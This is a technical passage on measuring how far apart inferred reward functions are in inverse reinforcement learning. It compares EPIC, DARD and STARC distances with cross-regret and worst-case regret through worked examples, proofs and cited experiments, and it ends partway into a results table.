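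The estimates are likely wrong because independent errors in two canonical rewards weaken the correlation between them, whether it is positive or negative. Noise then pulls every distance towards the value for uncorrelated rewards, 1.41 on this scale and 0.707 on EPIC's, so equivalent rewards look different and opposite rewards look less opposed than they are. Skalse and colleagues suggest instead that the estimates are too high because the calculation adds up absolute values, which makes all noise count as distance, but this does not explain why the estimate for the reversed reward is too low.

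The order of the four estimates is still correct, so noisy distances can be used to rank several rewards by their similarity to a reference, but they are a poor basis for deciding whether two rewards agree. A useful check is to shape a reward with a random potential and estimate the distance between the shaped reward and the original. The true distance is 0, so the estimate measures the error of the procedure itself.

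This check does not detect errors in the inferred rewards, and canonicalization cannot remove them. Nyanhongo and colleagues added random noise to shaped rewards before comparing them. With noise up to the size of the largest shaped reward, SRRD still did better than the other methods, but by a smaller margin. With noise up to five times that size, SRRD, DARD and EPIC all did about as badly as a plain correlation of the raw numbers.

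## Measuring regret in both directions

Cross-regret compares two rewards through behaviour instead of number by number. It is the cost of acting on one reward in place of the other, as a share of the return range. The calculation has six steps:

1. Fix the environment's dynamics and the distribution of starting states, and use them for both rewards.
2. Find an optimal policy for each reward, π₁ for R₁ and π₂ for R₂.
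3. Calculate the expected return of both policies under R₁, written J₁(π₁) and J₁(π₂).
4. Find the lowest expected return under R₁. An optimal policy for −R₁ is the worst policy for R₁, so the same planning algorithm will do.
5. Divide the loss by the return range: cross-regret under R₁ = [J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂)] / [J₁(π₁) − lowest J₁].
6. Exchange the two rewards, repeat steps 3 to 5, and report both results.

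A result of 0 means π₂ is also optimal under R₁, and a result of 1 means no policy does worse than π₂ under R₁.

The analyst does not need to canonicalize the rewards first, because positive scaling, potential shaping and S′-redistribution leave the result unchanged. The two rewards can have different discount factors, because the formula never combines returns from both. The formula fails only when a reward gives every policy the same return, because the range of returns is then zero. The analyst should report such a reward separately.

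In the running example, the best option is worth 1 and the worst is worth 0 under all three rewards, so every return range is 1. The optimal policy is to choose A under R1 and R2, the rewards from person P's two sessions, and B under R3, the reward from person Q.

| Reward used for scoring | Loss from R1's policy (A) | Loss from R2's policy (A) | Loss from R3's policy (B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (P, first session) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
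| R2 (P, second session) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| R3 (Q) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

P's two sessions have a cross-regret of 0 in both directions, although their EPIC distance is 0.5. P's first session and Q have a cross-regret of 0.5 in both directions. For P's second session and Q, cross-regret depends on the direction. Choosing for Q with P's reward gives Q a regret of half the range, while choosing for P with Q's reward gives P the worst option available.

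### Scores that assume a true reward

The distinction between errors in a reward and errors in behaviour dates back at least to 2007, when Ramachandran and Amir's *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* defined a loss for each of two uses of IRL. The first use, such as understanding a poker opponent, needs the reward itself, and the second, copying an expert, needs a policy. Reward loss is the distance between the actual and estimated rewards, compared state by state. Policy loss is the difference between the returns of an optimal policy and the chosen policy under the actual reward, calculated from each starting state and combined into one number.

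Ramachandran and Amir's algorithm produces a probability distribution over rewards. They proved that the mean of this distribution minimizes the expected squared reward loss, and that the optimal policy for this mean reward minimizes the expected policy loss. The second proof relies on a fixed policy's return being a weighted sum of rewards, so its average return over many possible rewards equals its return under the average reward. The two losses still measure different things, and they plotted them separately in tests on random environments with 10 to 1,000 states.

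*PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) describes a case where an analyst knows that one action is worse than another in some state. Finding out how much worse improves the estimate of the reward, but it may not improve a policy that already avoids the worse action.

In *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*, Levine, Popović and Koltun (2011) scored IRL algorithms by expected value difference. This is the expected return of the optimal policy for the true reward minus that of the optimal policy for the learned reward, with both returns measured under the true reward. They repeated the test in four new environments per training environment to check that the learned reward depended on the right features. In *Hyperbolic Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rusu, Praturu and colleagues (2026)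 still use this score on the same benchmark, a grid world of coloured objects.

Both policy loss and the expected value difference require a true reward. Rusu and colleagues also studied recordings of visitors walking through a museum gallery, where there was no true reward, so they measured how far simulated paths strayed from the recorded ones. Cross-regret can also be used in such cases if there are two inferred rewards to compare. It is the expected value difference calculated twice, with each reward serving once as the standard, and then divided by the return range. It measures how much the two rewards' recommendations conflict, but not which reward is closer to the true reward.

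If a designer plans to use P's reward to make choices for Q, only the loss under Q's reward matters.

### Asymmetry and clustering

The two directions can differ by far more than they do in the running example. Suppose one person slightly prefers A to B, with a reward that gives A, B and C the values 1, 0.99 and 0. Another person wants only B, with a reward that gives them 0, 1 and 0. Choosing B has a regret of 0.01 under the first reward, while choosing A has a regret of 1 under the second.

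Many methods for grouping objects need a single number for each pair. The analyst could take the larger of the two regrets or their mean, and either gives a symmetric measure. But neither satisfies the triangle inequality, under which the distance between two objects is never more than the sum of their distances to a third.

| Pair | Larger direction | Mean of both directions |
|---|---|---|
| R1 and R2 | 0 | 0 |
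| R1 and R3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| R2 and R3 | 1 | 0.75 |

Going from R2 to R3 through R1 gives 0 + 0.5 = 0.5, which is less than the direct figure in both columns. The inequality fails because the comparison of R1 with R2 involves only option A, which is optimal under both. It leaves out the value of B, which is 0.5 under R1 and 0 under R2, and this difference matters when B is optimal under R3.

The failure can be much worse. If B is worth 0.99 under R1 and A is worth 0.99 under R3, the cross-regret between R1 and R3 falls to 0.01 in both directions. The cross-regret between R1 and R2 is still 0, but R3's policy has a regret of 1 under R2. Two rewards can therefore each be very close to a third and still have the maximum regret between them in one direction.

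To cluster rewards with EPIC, an analyst therefore only needs to compare every reward with one reference, but with cross-regret the analyst has to compare every pair. For 20 rewards, this takes 380 evaluations of one reward's policy under another reward, and only 40 policy searches, one for the best and one for the worst policy under each reward.

The choice of clustering algorithm also matters. Single-linkage clustering merges two groups as soon as any member of one is close enough to any member of the other. With a threshold of 0.5, it would put all three rewards in one cluster, even though R2 and R3 have a cross-regret of 1 in one direction. Complete-linkage clustering merges groups only if every pair across them is close enough. If the analyst uses the larger of each pair's two cross-regrets and a threshold of 0.1, following any member's policy loses at most a tenth of the range under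 the reward of any other member of the same cluster. This guarantee does not depend on the triangle inequality.

### What to divide by

An unscaled loss is in the units of the reward used to measure it. That is fine for the expected value difference, which uses one true reward to score every algorithm, but two inferred rewards have no common unit.

Dividing regret by the optimal return gives a percentage loss that changes when a constant is added to the reward. Under R1, choosing B instead of A loses 0.5 out of 1, or 50%. If the analyst adds 10 to every option, the same choice loses 0.5 out of 11, or about 5%, although P's preferences have not changed. Dividing by the return range avoids this problem because the constant cancels.

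However, the range depends on the worst policy, which may be one nobody would follow. Suppose the environment also offered an action worth −100 under every reward. Each return range would grow from 1 to 101, and the cross-regret between P's first session and Q would fall from 0.5 to 0.005. An analyst who saw only the second figure would mistake it for near-perfect agreement.

Another option is to divide by the gap between the optimal policy and one that acts at random. Scores are then easy to interpret, since 1 means that the other reward's policy does only as well as chance, and anything above 1 means that it does worse. But a random policy would take the disastrous action a quarter of the time, so the score for the same pair would still be only 0.02. A better remedy is to calculate the range over plausible policies, such as those that use only actions that occur in the data. Publishing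 the unscaled losses and ranges as well lets readers apply a different normalizer.

### Where the agent starts

Bajgar and colleagues define regret separately for each starting state and then average it over the distribution of starting states. This average can hide a serious conflict. Suppose two rewards agree completely in one part of an environment and are exact opposites in another. The agent cannot move between the parts, and the return range is 1 in both. The cross-regret is 0.01 if the agent starts in the second part 1% of the time, and 0.5 if it starts there half the time.

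Weighting starting states by their frequency in the recorded data is a reasonable default, but mistakes are often most serious in rare starting states. Listing the loss for each starting state avoids having to choose weights. The analyst then needs policies that are optimal from every state, not only the usual starting points.

A stricter check is to measure regret for single decisions. Bajgar and colleagues define immediate regret as the return an agent loses by taking the policy's action once and acting optimally afterwards. If the immediate regret is at most (1 − γ)ε in every state, the discounted losses add up to a total regret of at most ε from any starting state. With γ = 0.9, a policy whose immediate regret never exceeds 0.01 has a total regret of at most 0.1.

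### Ties and near-ties

A reward can have several optimal policies, and these may perform very differently under another reward. Suppose an inference gives A, B and C the values 1, 1 and 0. Choosing A, choosing B and any mixture of the two are all optimal. Under R1, the policy that chooses A has a regret of 0 and the policy that chooses B has a regret of 0.5. The cross-regret under R1 is 0 or 0.5 depending on how the software breaks the tie, and many programs take the first action on the list. The regret in the other direction is always 0, because R1's policy chooses A, which is also optimal under the tied reward.

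The analyst can report the whole interval, which here runs from 0 to 0.5. To find its ends, the analyst identifies the optimal actions in each state under the tied reward, removes all other actions from the environment, and finds the best and worst remaining policies under R1. If the reward is zero everywhere, all actions remain and the interval runs from 0 to 1.

Exact ties are rare in rewards that an algorithm estimates from data, but near-ties cause the same problem and make it harder to notice. With the values 1, 0.999 and 0, A is optimal and the cross-regret under R1 is 0. Swapping the first two values makes B optimal and raises the cross-regret to 0.5, although the two estimates differ by far less than the error in most inferences. A simple precaution is to treat actions as tied when their values differ by less than the estimation error, and to report the interval.

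### Optimal or noisy policies

In step 2, an analyst can use the noisy policies of the Boltzmann model instead of optimal ones, and measure how much return the agent loses when one reward's policy replaces the other's. With β = 4 in the running example, the agent picks the best option about 87% of the time, the middle one 12% and the worst one 2%.

| Pair | Reward used for scoring | Optimal policies | Boltzmann policies |
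|---|---|---|---|
| R1 and R2 | Either | 0 | 0.05 |
| R1 and R3 | Either | 0.5 | 0.37 |
| R2 and R3 | R2 | 1 | 0.80 |
| R2 and R3 | R3 | 0.5 | 0.48 |

P's two sessions now show a small loss, because a noisy agent sometimes picks its second choice, and that choice differs between the sessions. The other figures are lower because both policies in each pair are partly random. With β = 0, every policy is completely random and every cross-regret is 0, so a cross-regret figure means little unless the analyst also reports β.

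Boltzmann policies change gradually with the reward, so a near-tie cannot flip the result. Their main drawback is that the result again depends on the scale of the rewards. Multiplying R1 by 10 makes the agent choose A almost every time, which earns more under R1 than R1's own noisy policy does. The cross-regret under R1 is then −0.07, even though R1 and its scaled version are equivalent. Rescaling both rewards to the same return range before calculating the policies prevents this.

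Levine and colleagues used optimal deterministic policies because noisy ones would have unfairly disadvantaged algorithms that do not assume a noisy agent. Rusu and colleagues report results for both kinds. When comparing two people's rewards, the choice depends on how the rewards will be used. If a machine will act on them, optimal policies are the right ones to compare, and the machine may well do better than the person it learned from. Bajgar and colleagues point out that the Boltzmann model gives some probability to every inferior action, which a machine can avoid. For predicting what people will do, Boltzmann policies with the β from the inference are more suitable.

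### When training fails

In an environment with a few hundred states, standard planning algorithms find an optimal policy to any precision the analyst wants. In larger environments, the analyst has to train a policy by reinforcement learning, which can fail. Gleave and colleagues warn that a good reward then looks bad because the algorithm did not optimize it.

Suppose training on R2 gets stuck on option C, which is worth 0.5 under R2, without finding A, which is worth 1. C is worth nothing under R1, so the calculation gives a cross-regret of 1 under R1. P's two sessions then appear to conflict completely, although the correct cross-regret is 0.

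Calculating regret in the other direction reveals the mistake. Under R2, the policy trained on R1 earns 1 and the policy trained on R2 earns only 0.5, so the cross-regret is −0.5. It could not be negative if the policy trained on R2 were optimal for R2. A simple way to catch such mistakes is to score every policy under every reward and check that none does better under a reward than the policy trained on it.

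Negative values occur in practice. Gleave and colleagues trained policies for a simulated maze where an agent must get around a wall to reach a goal, with nine training runs for each reward. In a version with the wall in a different place, policies trained on the true reward earned an average of −6.59 under that reward, while policies trained on a reward learned from comparisons between pairs of paths earned −5.04. Training on the true reward must therefore have fallen short of the optimum by about 1.55 or more on average. In the original maze, policies trained on two learned rewards earned only 0.28 and 0.38 less than those trained on the true reward. If training errors there were of similar size, these differences are too small to interpret.

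Rerunning the training with different random seeds shows how much the outcome depends on luck. The analyst should score each resulting policy under the reward it was trained on and keep the best one. If a policy trained on another reward scores even higher, the analyst can use that policy instead. The runs have to be long enough to find good policies, because failed training can also look like agreement. If two runs end in the same mediocre policy, the cross-regret is 0 in both directions, and the test for negative values does not detect the failure.

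Repeating the training with different seeds is slow. Gleave and colleagues needed about 16 minutes per policy in their simple acceleration task. At that rate, finding the best and worst policies for five rewards with nine seeds each would take about 25 hours if the runs were done one after another.

Some IRL algorithms produce a policy along with the reward. Using that policy in a cross-regret calculation saves time but can hide problems with the learned reward. In the maze experiment, one such policy earned −5.43 under the true reward, but policies trained from scratch on the learned reward earned −27.3. Gleave and colleagues suggest that the learned reward was reasonable only for the transitions that the accompanying policy made. Scoring both kinds of policy under the learned reward helps to find the cause. If the new policies earn more than the accompanying one, the learned reward favours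 bad behaviour, and if they earn less, training has failed.

### Scoring a reward on recorded behaviour

Cross-regret compares two inferences, so an error in either behavioural model can distort the result. An alternative is to infer a reward from one dataset and test it directly on the behaviour in the other. *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2024) provides a score for this test, which measures how suboptimal a demonstrator's behaviour is under a candidate reward. The score is the optimal return under that reward minus the return the behaviour earns, so lower scores mean better compatibility.

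In their example, a person can eat a muffin, a cake or a soup, and eats the muffin. A reward of 0.99 for the muffin, 1 for the cake and −1 for the soup has a score of 0.01, while a reward of −1, −1 and 1 for the same foods has a score of 2. The muffin isn't the best choice under either reward, so a strict test would reject both, although the first is nearly right.

Real people are rarely optimal under any simple reward. *Reward Compatibility* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2025) therefore lets the analyst state a range for how much return the demonstrator is likely to give up. The score is the distance between the actual loss and that range.

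They estimate the demonstrator's return by adding up the candidate reward along each recorded path and averaging the totals. The reward can come from other recordings, so an analyst can score Q's behaviour under P's reward. Suppose each session in the running example has ten choices, and the analyst scores all three sessions under R1.

| Session | Choices | Average reward under R1 | Loss | Loss beyond 0.1 |
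|---|---|---|---|---|
| P, first | A 8 times, B twice | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| P, second | A 8 times, C twice | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Q | B 8 times, A twice | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

R1 was inferred from P's first session, which has a loss of 0.1 under R1. That loss is a natural allowance for ordinary inconsistency, and the last column shows how far each session's loss exceeds it. By this measure, R1 fits P's second session better than Q's. The number of recorded paths needed for a given accuracy grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidate rewards, so one dataset can be used to test many of them.

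A low score is weak evidence that a reward is correct. Lazzati and colleagues note that a reward of 0.99 for the muffin, −1 for the cake and 1 for the soup also scores 0.01, although the person hates soup. Watching someone eat muffins doesn't show how they would rank the cake and the soup. A reward that is the same for every option scores 0 on any behaviour, and multiplying a reward by a small number shrinks its score. Dividing the score by the range of returns corrects for scale, and a range of zero identifies a constant reward.

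The score also depends on the optimal return, which an analyst may be unable to determine from recordings alone. Lazzati and colleagues prove this with an environment that offers two actions, where the demonstrator always takes the same one. Under the candidate reward, the score is 0 if the other action leads to a worthless state and 1 if it leads to a valuable one. Even unlimited recordings would not show which is true, because the demonstrator never takes that action. Lazzati and colleagues propose reporting the lowest and highest scores consistent with the data, here 0 and 1. Cross-regret has the same weakness because it also requires optimal policies. An analyst who knows the dynamics only from recordings should report a range for it as well.

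## What each measure guarantees about the other

A reward distance usually takes less work to calculate than a cross-regret. For some distance measures, a small distance guarantees a small cross-regret, up to a constant factor that can be very large. A small cross-regret does not guarantee a small distance, because two rewards can have a cross-regret of 0 in both directions and still be almost as far apart as possible.

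### EPIC's regret bound

Gleave and colleagues prove a bound for environments with finitely many states and actions. Let π₁ and π₂ be optimal policies for two rewards R₁ and R₂, and let D be the EPIC distance between the rewards. Then

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ 16K‖R₁‖₂D / (1 − γ).

The left side is the return lost under R₁ by following R₂'s optimal policy, before dividing by the return range. On the right, ‖R₁‖₂ is the size of the reward, which puts the bound in R₁'s units. The factor 1/(1 − γ) is the total weight of all time steps, 1 + γ + γ² + …. Swapping the two rewards gives a bound, with the same D, on the return lost under R₂ by following R₁'s optimal policy.

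K depends on how well the coverage distribution covers the transitions the two optimal policies make. For both policies and at every time step, K times each transition's weight in the coverage distribution must be at least the probability that the policy makes that transition at that step. If an optimal policy sometimes makes a transition that has zero weight, no K is large enough and the theorem gives no bound.

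The running example shows why this condition is necessary. If only options B and C carry weight, the EPIC distance between R1 (person P's first session) and R3 (person Q) is 0, although their cross-regret is 0.5 in both directions. The theorem gives no bound here because R1's optimal policy chooses A, which has no weight. If A carries 1% of the weight and B and C share the rest equally, the distance is only 0.15, but K is 100.

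Nyanhongo and colleagues adapt the proof to their own distance, SRRD, and their version shows where the number 16 comes from:

1. Let Δ be the average absolute difference between two rewards over the coverage distribution. The return of either optimal policy differs by at most KΔ/(1 − γ) between the two rewards. Regret involves two policies, so it is at most 2KΔ/(1 − γ).
2. Apply this to the canonical rewards after rescaling both to size 1. Δ is then at most 2D, so the regret is at most 4KD/(1 − γ).
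3. Undo the rescaling by multiplying by the size of the canonical reward. EPIC's canonical form has four terms, each no larger than R₁ itself, so this size is at most 4‖R₁‖₂. Four times four is 16.

SRRD's canonical form has eight terms, so its bound has 32 instead of 16 and is otherwise the same. The proof assumes that the start and end states of sampled transitions have the same distribution. This assumption fails if the sample includes a final state, or a starting state the agent never returns to. In the ten-state example that Nyanhongo and colleagues use to illustrate SRRD, one state appears only at the start of transitions and two appear only at the end. The guarantee therefore does not cover many of the incomplete samples they designed SRRD to handle.

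### How loose the bound can be

Consider an environment with 100 states and 4 actions, and a uniform coverage distribution. There are 100 × 4 × 100 = 40,000 transitions, each with a weight of 1/40,000. An optimal policy may make one of them with certainty at some time step, so K can reach 40,000. With γ = 0.99, the factor in front of ‖R₁‖₂D is

16 × 40,000 × 100 = 6.4 × 10⁷.

Suppose R₁ has size 1 and all its values lie between −1 and 1. Every policy then has an expected return between −100 and 100, so no regret can exceed 200. The bound is tighter than this only if D is below about 0.000003, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.99999999998. The error in estimating D is usually larger than that. When Gleave and colleagues estimated the EPIC distance between a reward and itself in their maze experiment, they got between 0.00004 and 0.00006.

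Leaving impossible transitions out of the coverage distribution makes K smaller. If each action always leads to one state, only 400 of the 40,000 transitions are possible, and uniform coverage of those 400 reduces K to at most 400. However, EPIC's canonical form still averages over impossible transitions, and Skalse and colleagues warn that some of EPIC's theoretical results fail when the coverage distribution differs from the distribution used to compute the canonical form.

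The bound is more useful for showing that regret approaches 0 as D does, whichever reward the analyst uses to measure regret. The dynamics affect the bound only through K, which under uniform coverage is at most 40,000 in every environment with these states and actions. A single distance therefore limits regret in all of these environments, including ones not yet built, whereas a cross-regret applies only to the environment where the analyst calculated it.

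### From optimal policies to worst-case regret

Training on R₂ may stop long before the agent reaches an optimal policy, and a guarantee about optimal policies does not cover that agent. Skalse and colleagues use a stricter measure that does, called worst-case regret. It is the largest loss in return under R₁ from any change of policy that does not lower the return under R₂, divided by the range of returns under R₁. Switching from R₁'s optimal policy to R₂'s is one such change, so worst-case regret is never smaller than cross-regret.

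In the running example, the rewards from P's two sessions, R1 = (1, 0.5, 0) and R2 = (1, 0, 0.5), have a cross-regret of 0. Suppose an agent at first chooses between A and B by tossing a coin, then switches to always choosing C.

| Policy | Return under R1 | Return under R2 |
|---|---|---|
| Coin toss between A and B | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Always C | 0 | 0.5 |

The switch does not change the return under R2 but lowers it by 0.75 under R1. The return range is 1, so the worst-case regret under R1 is at least 0.75.

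No permitted change loses more. Suppose a change takes probability x away from A and adds probability y to C. The probability of B must then fall by y − x. The return under R2 changes by −x + 0.5y, so the change is permitted only if x is at most 0.5y. The loss under R1 is

x + 0.5(y − x) = 0.5x + 0.5y,

which is then at most 0.75y. Since y cannot exceed 1, the worst-case regret is exactly 0.75. The same argument with B and C exchanged gives 0.75 under R2.

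| Pair | EPIC distance | Cross-regret, each direction | Worst-case regret, each direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 and R2 | 0.5 | 0 and 0 | 0.75 and 0.75 |
| R1 and R3 | 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.75 and 0.75 |
| R2 and R3 | 0.866 | 1 and 0.5 | 1 and 1 |

Worst-case regret ranks the pairs the same way the distance does, with the first two tied and the third higher. Cross-regret ranks them differently because it depends only on each pair's two optimal policies.

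Two rewards can have a cross-regret of 0 even when the distance between them is close to its maximum. Suppose there are 101 options, and option A is worth 1 under both rewards. Under one reward, the next 50 options are worth 0.99 and the last 50 are worth 0. Under the other, these values are swapped. Choosing A is optimal under both, so the cross-regret is 0 in both directions. With equal weight on every option, the correlation between the rewards is −0.98 and the EPIC distance is 0.99, out of a maximum of 1. If A became unavailable, each reward's new optimal policy would be one of the worst under the other.

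### Soundness, completeness and uniqueness

Skalse and colleagues ask two things of a distance d for a fixed environment. Let W be the worst-case regret under R₁.

- The distance is sound if there is a constant U such that W ≤ U × d for every pair of rewards. A small distance then guarantees a small worst-case regret.
- The distance is complete if there is a constant L above 0 such that W ≥ L × d for every pair. A large distance then guarantees that some change of policy is costly. Completeness also requires a distance of 0 between any two rewards that each give every policy the same return.

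The formal definitions multiply the right side by the return range instead of dividing the left side by it, which avoids dividing by zero when R₁ gives every policy the same return.

Every STARC distance is provably both sound and complete, whichever canonicalization and norms the analyst chooses within the rules of the family. Worst-case regret therefore lies between L × d and U × d, where d is the distance between the two rewards and L and U are positive constants that depend on the STARC distance chosen.

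They also prove that any two distances with both properties are equivalent up to constant factors. The argument is short. If d is complete with constant L, and another distance d′ is sound with constant U′, then

L × d ≤ W ≤ U′ × d′,

so d is at most U′/L times d′. Exchanging the two distances gives the inequality in the other direction. Skalse and colleagues conclude that one should not expect to improve on STARC distances in any substantial way.

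Two distances that agree only within a factor of three can rank the same pairs of rewards differently, so the choice between them can matter in practice. For example, one might assign 0.1 to the first pair and 0.2 to the second, while the other assigns 0.2 and 0.1. In experiments, the choice of norm changed how closely a STARC distance followed regret.

The theorems are also easy to misread as statements about optimal policies. In a February 2025 plain-language summary of the STARC paper, its first author, Joar Skalse, describes a STARC distance as small if and only if optimizing either reward leads to similar outcomes. This is correct if optimizing includes any step that does not lower the return, but not if it means optimizing fully, because P's two rewards then lead to the same choice although their distance is half the maximum. The paper acknowledges that its definition of regret is strong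 and that a weaker one might allow more permissive distances.

### Why regret follows the angle between rewards

The link between distance and worst-case regret has a geometric explanation. A policy's occupancy measure gives each transition a weight, and the policy's expected return is the sum of each transition's reward times its weight. The weights define a point in a space with one dimension per transition. The points for all policies form a polytope, a solid with flat sides and finitely many corners.

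In the running example, the polytope is a triangle whose corners are the policies that always choose A, always choose B and always choose C. Every other policy is a mixture of these three. Return is linear on the triangle, so for a given reward, policies with the same return lie on a straight line, and all these lines are parallel.

One of R2's lines runs from corner C to the middle of the side between A and B. Every policy on it has a return of 0.5 under R2, but the return under R1 falls from 0.75 to 0 along the line, which is the loss calculated above. If R1's lines were parallel to R2's, the return under R1 would also be constant along this line. As the angle between the two sets of lines grows from zero, so does the possible loss under R1 while the return under R2 stays constant. Here the angle is 60 degrees, the same as the angle between the two centred rewards.

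Larger environments work the same way in more dimensions. With 100 states and 4 actions, a reward consists of 40,000 numbers, but the polytope has only 100 × (4 − 1) = 300 dimensions. A STARC canonicalization removes the other 39,700 dimensions, which correspond to potential shaping and S′-redistribution and do not affect the policy ordering. Rescaling then reduces each reward to a direction, and every STARC distance is equivalent, up to constant factors, to the angle between these directions after projection onto the polytope.

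Cross-regret does not follow this angle, because some corner of the polytope is always optimal and each corner is optimal for a range of reward directions. In the triangle, each range spans 120 degrees. Two rewards almost 120 degrees apart can therefore share an optimal policy, and two rewards a fraction of a degree apart can have different ones if a boundary between ranges separates them.

### How large the constants are

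Skalse and colleagues prove that U and L exist but do not calculate them. Without both values, an analyst who finds a STARC distance of 0.2 cannot say what regret to expect.

For an environment as small as the running example, the constants follow from the geometry of the triangle. With three certain outcomes of equal weight, the worst-case regret is always between 1 and 2.31 times the EPIC distance, which here is half the Euclidean STARC distance. For the three pairs in the table, the ratios of regret to EPIC distance are 1.5, 1.5 and 1.15. These constants are small enough to be useful. For example, if the distance is 0.1, no permitted change of policy loses more than 23% of the return range, and a cross-regret of 0.5 requires a distance of at least 0.22.

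Other environments have much more extreme constants. Suppose an agent starts in one of two rooms and makes a single choice there between two options, one worth 1 and the other worth 0. Two rewards agree on which option is worth 1 in the first room and disagree in the second. The VAL canonicalization ignores how often the agent starts in each room, so with Euclidean norms the distance between the two rewards is 1.41 out of a possible 2, however rarely the agent starts in the second room.

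The worst-case regret, by contrast, depends on the starting distribution. It is 1 if the agent starts in each room half the time, but 0.02 if the agent starts in the second room only 1% of the time. Half of this 0.02 is the loss from reversing the choice in the second room. The other half arises because the reversal raises the return under the other reward by 0.01, which allows an equal loss in the first room. The constant L for this environment can therefore be no higher than 0.02/1.41, or about 0.014, so a large distance is compatible with a negligible loss.

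The proof of completeness shows why this happens. It uses two policies whose occupancy measures lie at opposite ends of a sphere inside the polytope. When the agent rarely reaches some state, changing its behaviour there barely changes the occupancy measure, so the polytope is thin in that direction and only a small sphere fits.

The theorems also require finite numbers of states and actions, because their proofs use the fact that any two norms on a finite-dimensional space agree up to a constant factor. This can fail in infinite-dimensional spaces. An analyst can still estimate a STARC distance for a robot with continuous positions, but no theorem then links that distance to regret. Gleave and colleagues extend EPIC's bound to continuous environments. They assume a limit on how sharply rewards can change between similar transitions, and they replace K with a measure of how far the coverage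 distribution is from the transitions that the optimal policies make.

### Rewards that EPIC and DARD misjudge

Skalse and colleagues show that EPIC also limits the loss from changes between any two policies, not only optimal ones, in every environment. Like the original bound, this limit is relative to the size of R₁. They prove that no such limit exists relative to the return range, so EPIC is not sound by their definition. A reward can be very large while its return range is tiny if most of the reward depends on things the agent cannot influence.

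For example, an agent in a game of chance chooses option a or option b, then wins or loses with equal probability whichever it chose, and the game ends. Two reward functions both give 100 for a win and −100 for a loss, but the first adds 1 for choosing a and the second adds 1 for choosing b.

| | a, win | a, loss | b, win | b, loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First reward | 101 | −99 | 100 | −100 |
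| Second reward | 100 | −100 | 101 | −99 |

The agent's only choice is between a and b, and the two rewards rank them in opposite order, so the cross-regret is 1 in both directions. But with equal weight on the four transitions, the correlation is 0.99995 and the EPIC distance is 0.005. Raising the stakes from 100 to 10,000 lowers the distance to 0.00005 without changing the regret, so no constant U can work.

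Gleave and colleagues' bound still holds here. K is 2, the size of the reward is about 100 and there is only one time step, so the bound allows a loss of 16 × 2 × 100 × 0.005 = 16, and the actual loss is 1. Skalse and colleagues argue that a bound in these units is uninformative, because a loss nearly as large as the return range is serious however large the reward is. VAL averages over wins and losses before the rewards are compared, which leaves only the difference between a and b. The STARC distance is 2, the maximum.

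The small EPIC distance is still informative because it reflects the two rewards' agreement about winning and losing, which matters once the agent can influence the outcome. If option a started winning 60% of the time, for example, its expected reward would be 21 under the first reward and 20 under the second, while b's would be 0 and 1. Option a would then be better by a wide margin under both rewards.

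EPIC is not complete either. Skalse and colleagues give an example with two states, s₁ and s₂, where both rewards are zero except when the agent takes a particular action in s₁. The first reward then gives 1 if the agent stays in s₁ and a small positive amount, such as 0.1, if it moves to s₂. The second reward swaps these two numbers. Whatever the dynamics, taking the action in s₁ has a positive expected reward and nothing else is rewarded, so both rewards order policies identically, by how often they take that action in s₁, with earlier steps counting for more. But the two rewards differ by more than scaling and potential shaping, so the EPIC distance is above 0. With two actions, γ = 0.5 and equal weight on all eight transitions, it is 0.74, slightly more than for uncorrelated rewards.

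DARD, the distance that Wulfe and colleagues designed for known dynamics, is not complete. In the counterexample, the agent goes round a cycle of three states whichever of its two actions it takes. Both rewards are zero on every possible transition. On impossible transitions, one reward gives 1 for the first action and 0 for the second, and the other does the reverse. No behaviour could distinguish the two rewards, yet their DARD distance is 0.998 with γ = 0.9 and equal weight on all 18 combinations of state, action and next state, possible or not.

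Wulfe and colleagues did not derive a regret bound for DARD, and Skalse and colleagues leave open whether one exists. The game of chance rules out a bound relative to the return range. Like EPIC, DARD keeps a separate reward for each next state, and it also gives a distance of 0.005 in this game if all rewards after the game ends are zero.

### One environment or every environment

The completeness of STARC distances seems to contradict a remark by Gleave and colleagues that no reward distance can give a lower bound on regret in arbitrary environments. In their example, the environment moves to a random state whatever the agent does, so all policies have the same expected return as long as the reward does not depend on the action. The regret is therefore 0 for any two such rewards, however different they are.

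Both results are correct because they concern different kinds of distance. Once the analyst has fixed the coverage distribution and the discount factor, EPIC gives each pair of rewards a single distance for all environments. Even if that distance is above 0, the regret is 0 in the random environment, so no lower bound can hold in every environment. A STARC distance depends on the environment. In the random environment, every action has the same expected reward and the same expected future, so VAL turns every reward of this kind into zero. The distance between any two of them is then 0, like the regret, and the lower bound holds.

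In exchange for completeness, a STARC distance may be valid only in the setting for which the analyst calculated it. If P's reward will guide decisions in a new setting, the analyst has to either recalculate the distance with that setting's dynamics or use EPIC and accept a bound relative to the size of the reward instead of the return range.

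## How well reward distance has predicted behaviour

The constants in the regret bounds are usually too large or unknown, so researchers can rarely use the bounds to convert a distance of 0.1 or 0.4 into an expected loss. They have therefore run experiments to test whether distance predicts how well policies perform. They treat one reward as the true one, measure its distance from several others, find a policy for each of those and score the policies under the true reward. In tests from 2020 to 2023, small distances mostly went with good policies, but in a test published in October 2026, distance had almost no relation to performance.

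### Learned rewards in a maze

Gleave and colleagues tested EPIC in the walled maze described earlier. They produced four rewards by learning from data generated with the true reward:

- **Regression:** a neural network learned to predict the true reward of single transitions.
- **Preferences:** a network learned from comparisons between pairs of five-step path segments, with the true reward deciding which segment was better.
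- **Adversarial IRL (AIRL), two versions:** this method trains a policy and a reward together. The policy learns to imitate an expert, and the reward learns to tell the policy's behaviour from the expert's. In one version the reward depends only on the state, and in the other on the state and the action.

Only AIRL infers a reward from behaviour. It had 100,000 steps of an expert's behaviour to learn from.

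For each reward, the table shows its EPIC distance from the true reward under three coverage distributions and the average true return of policies trained on it. Returns closer to zero are better. The last row is a reward that Gleave and colleagues wrote by hand to defeat EPIC.

| Reward | Random coverage | Expert coverage | Mixed coverage | Return, original maze | Return, moved wall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
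| True reward | 0.00006 | 0.00005 | 0.00004 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
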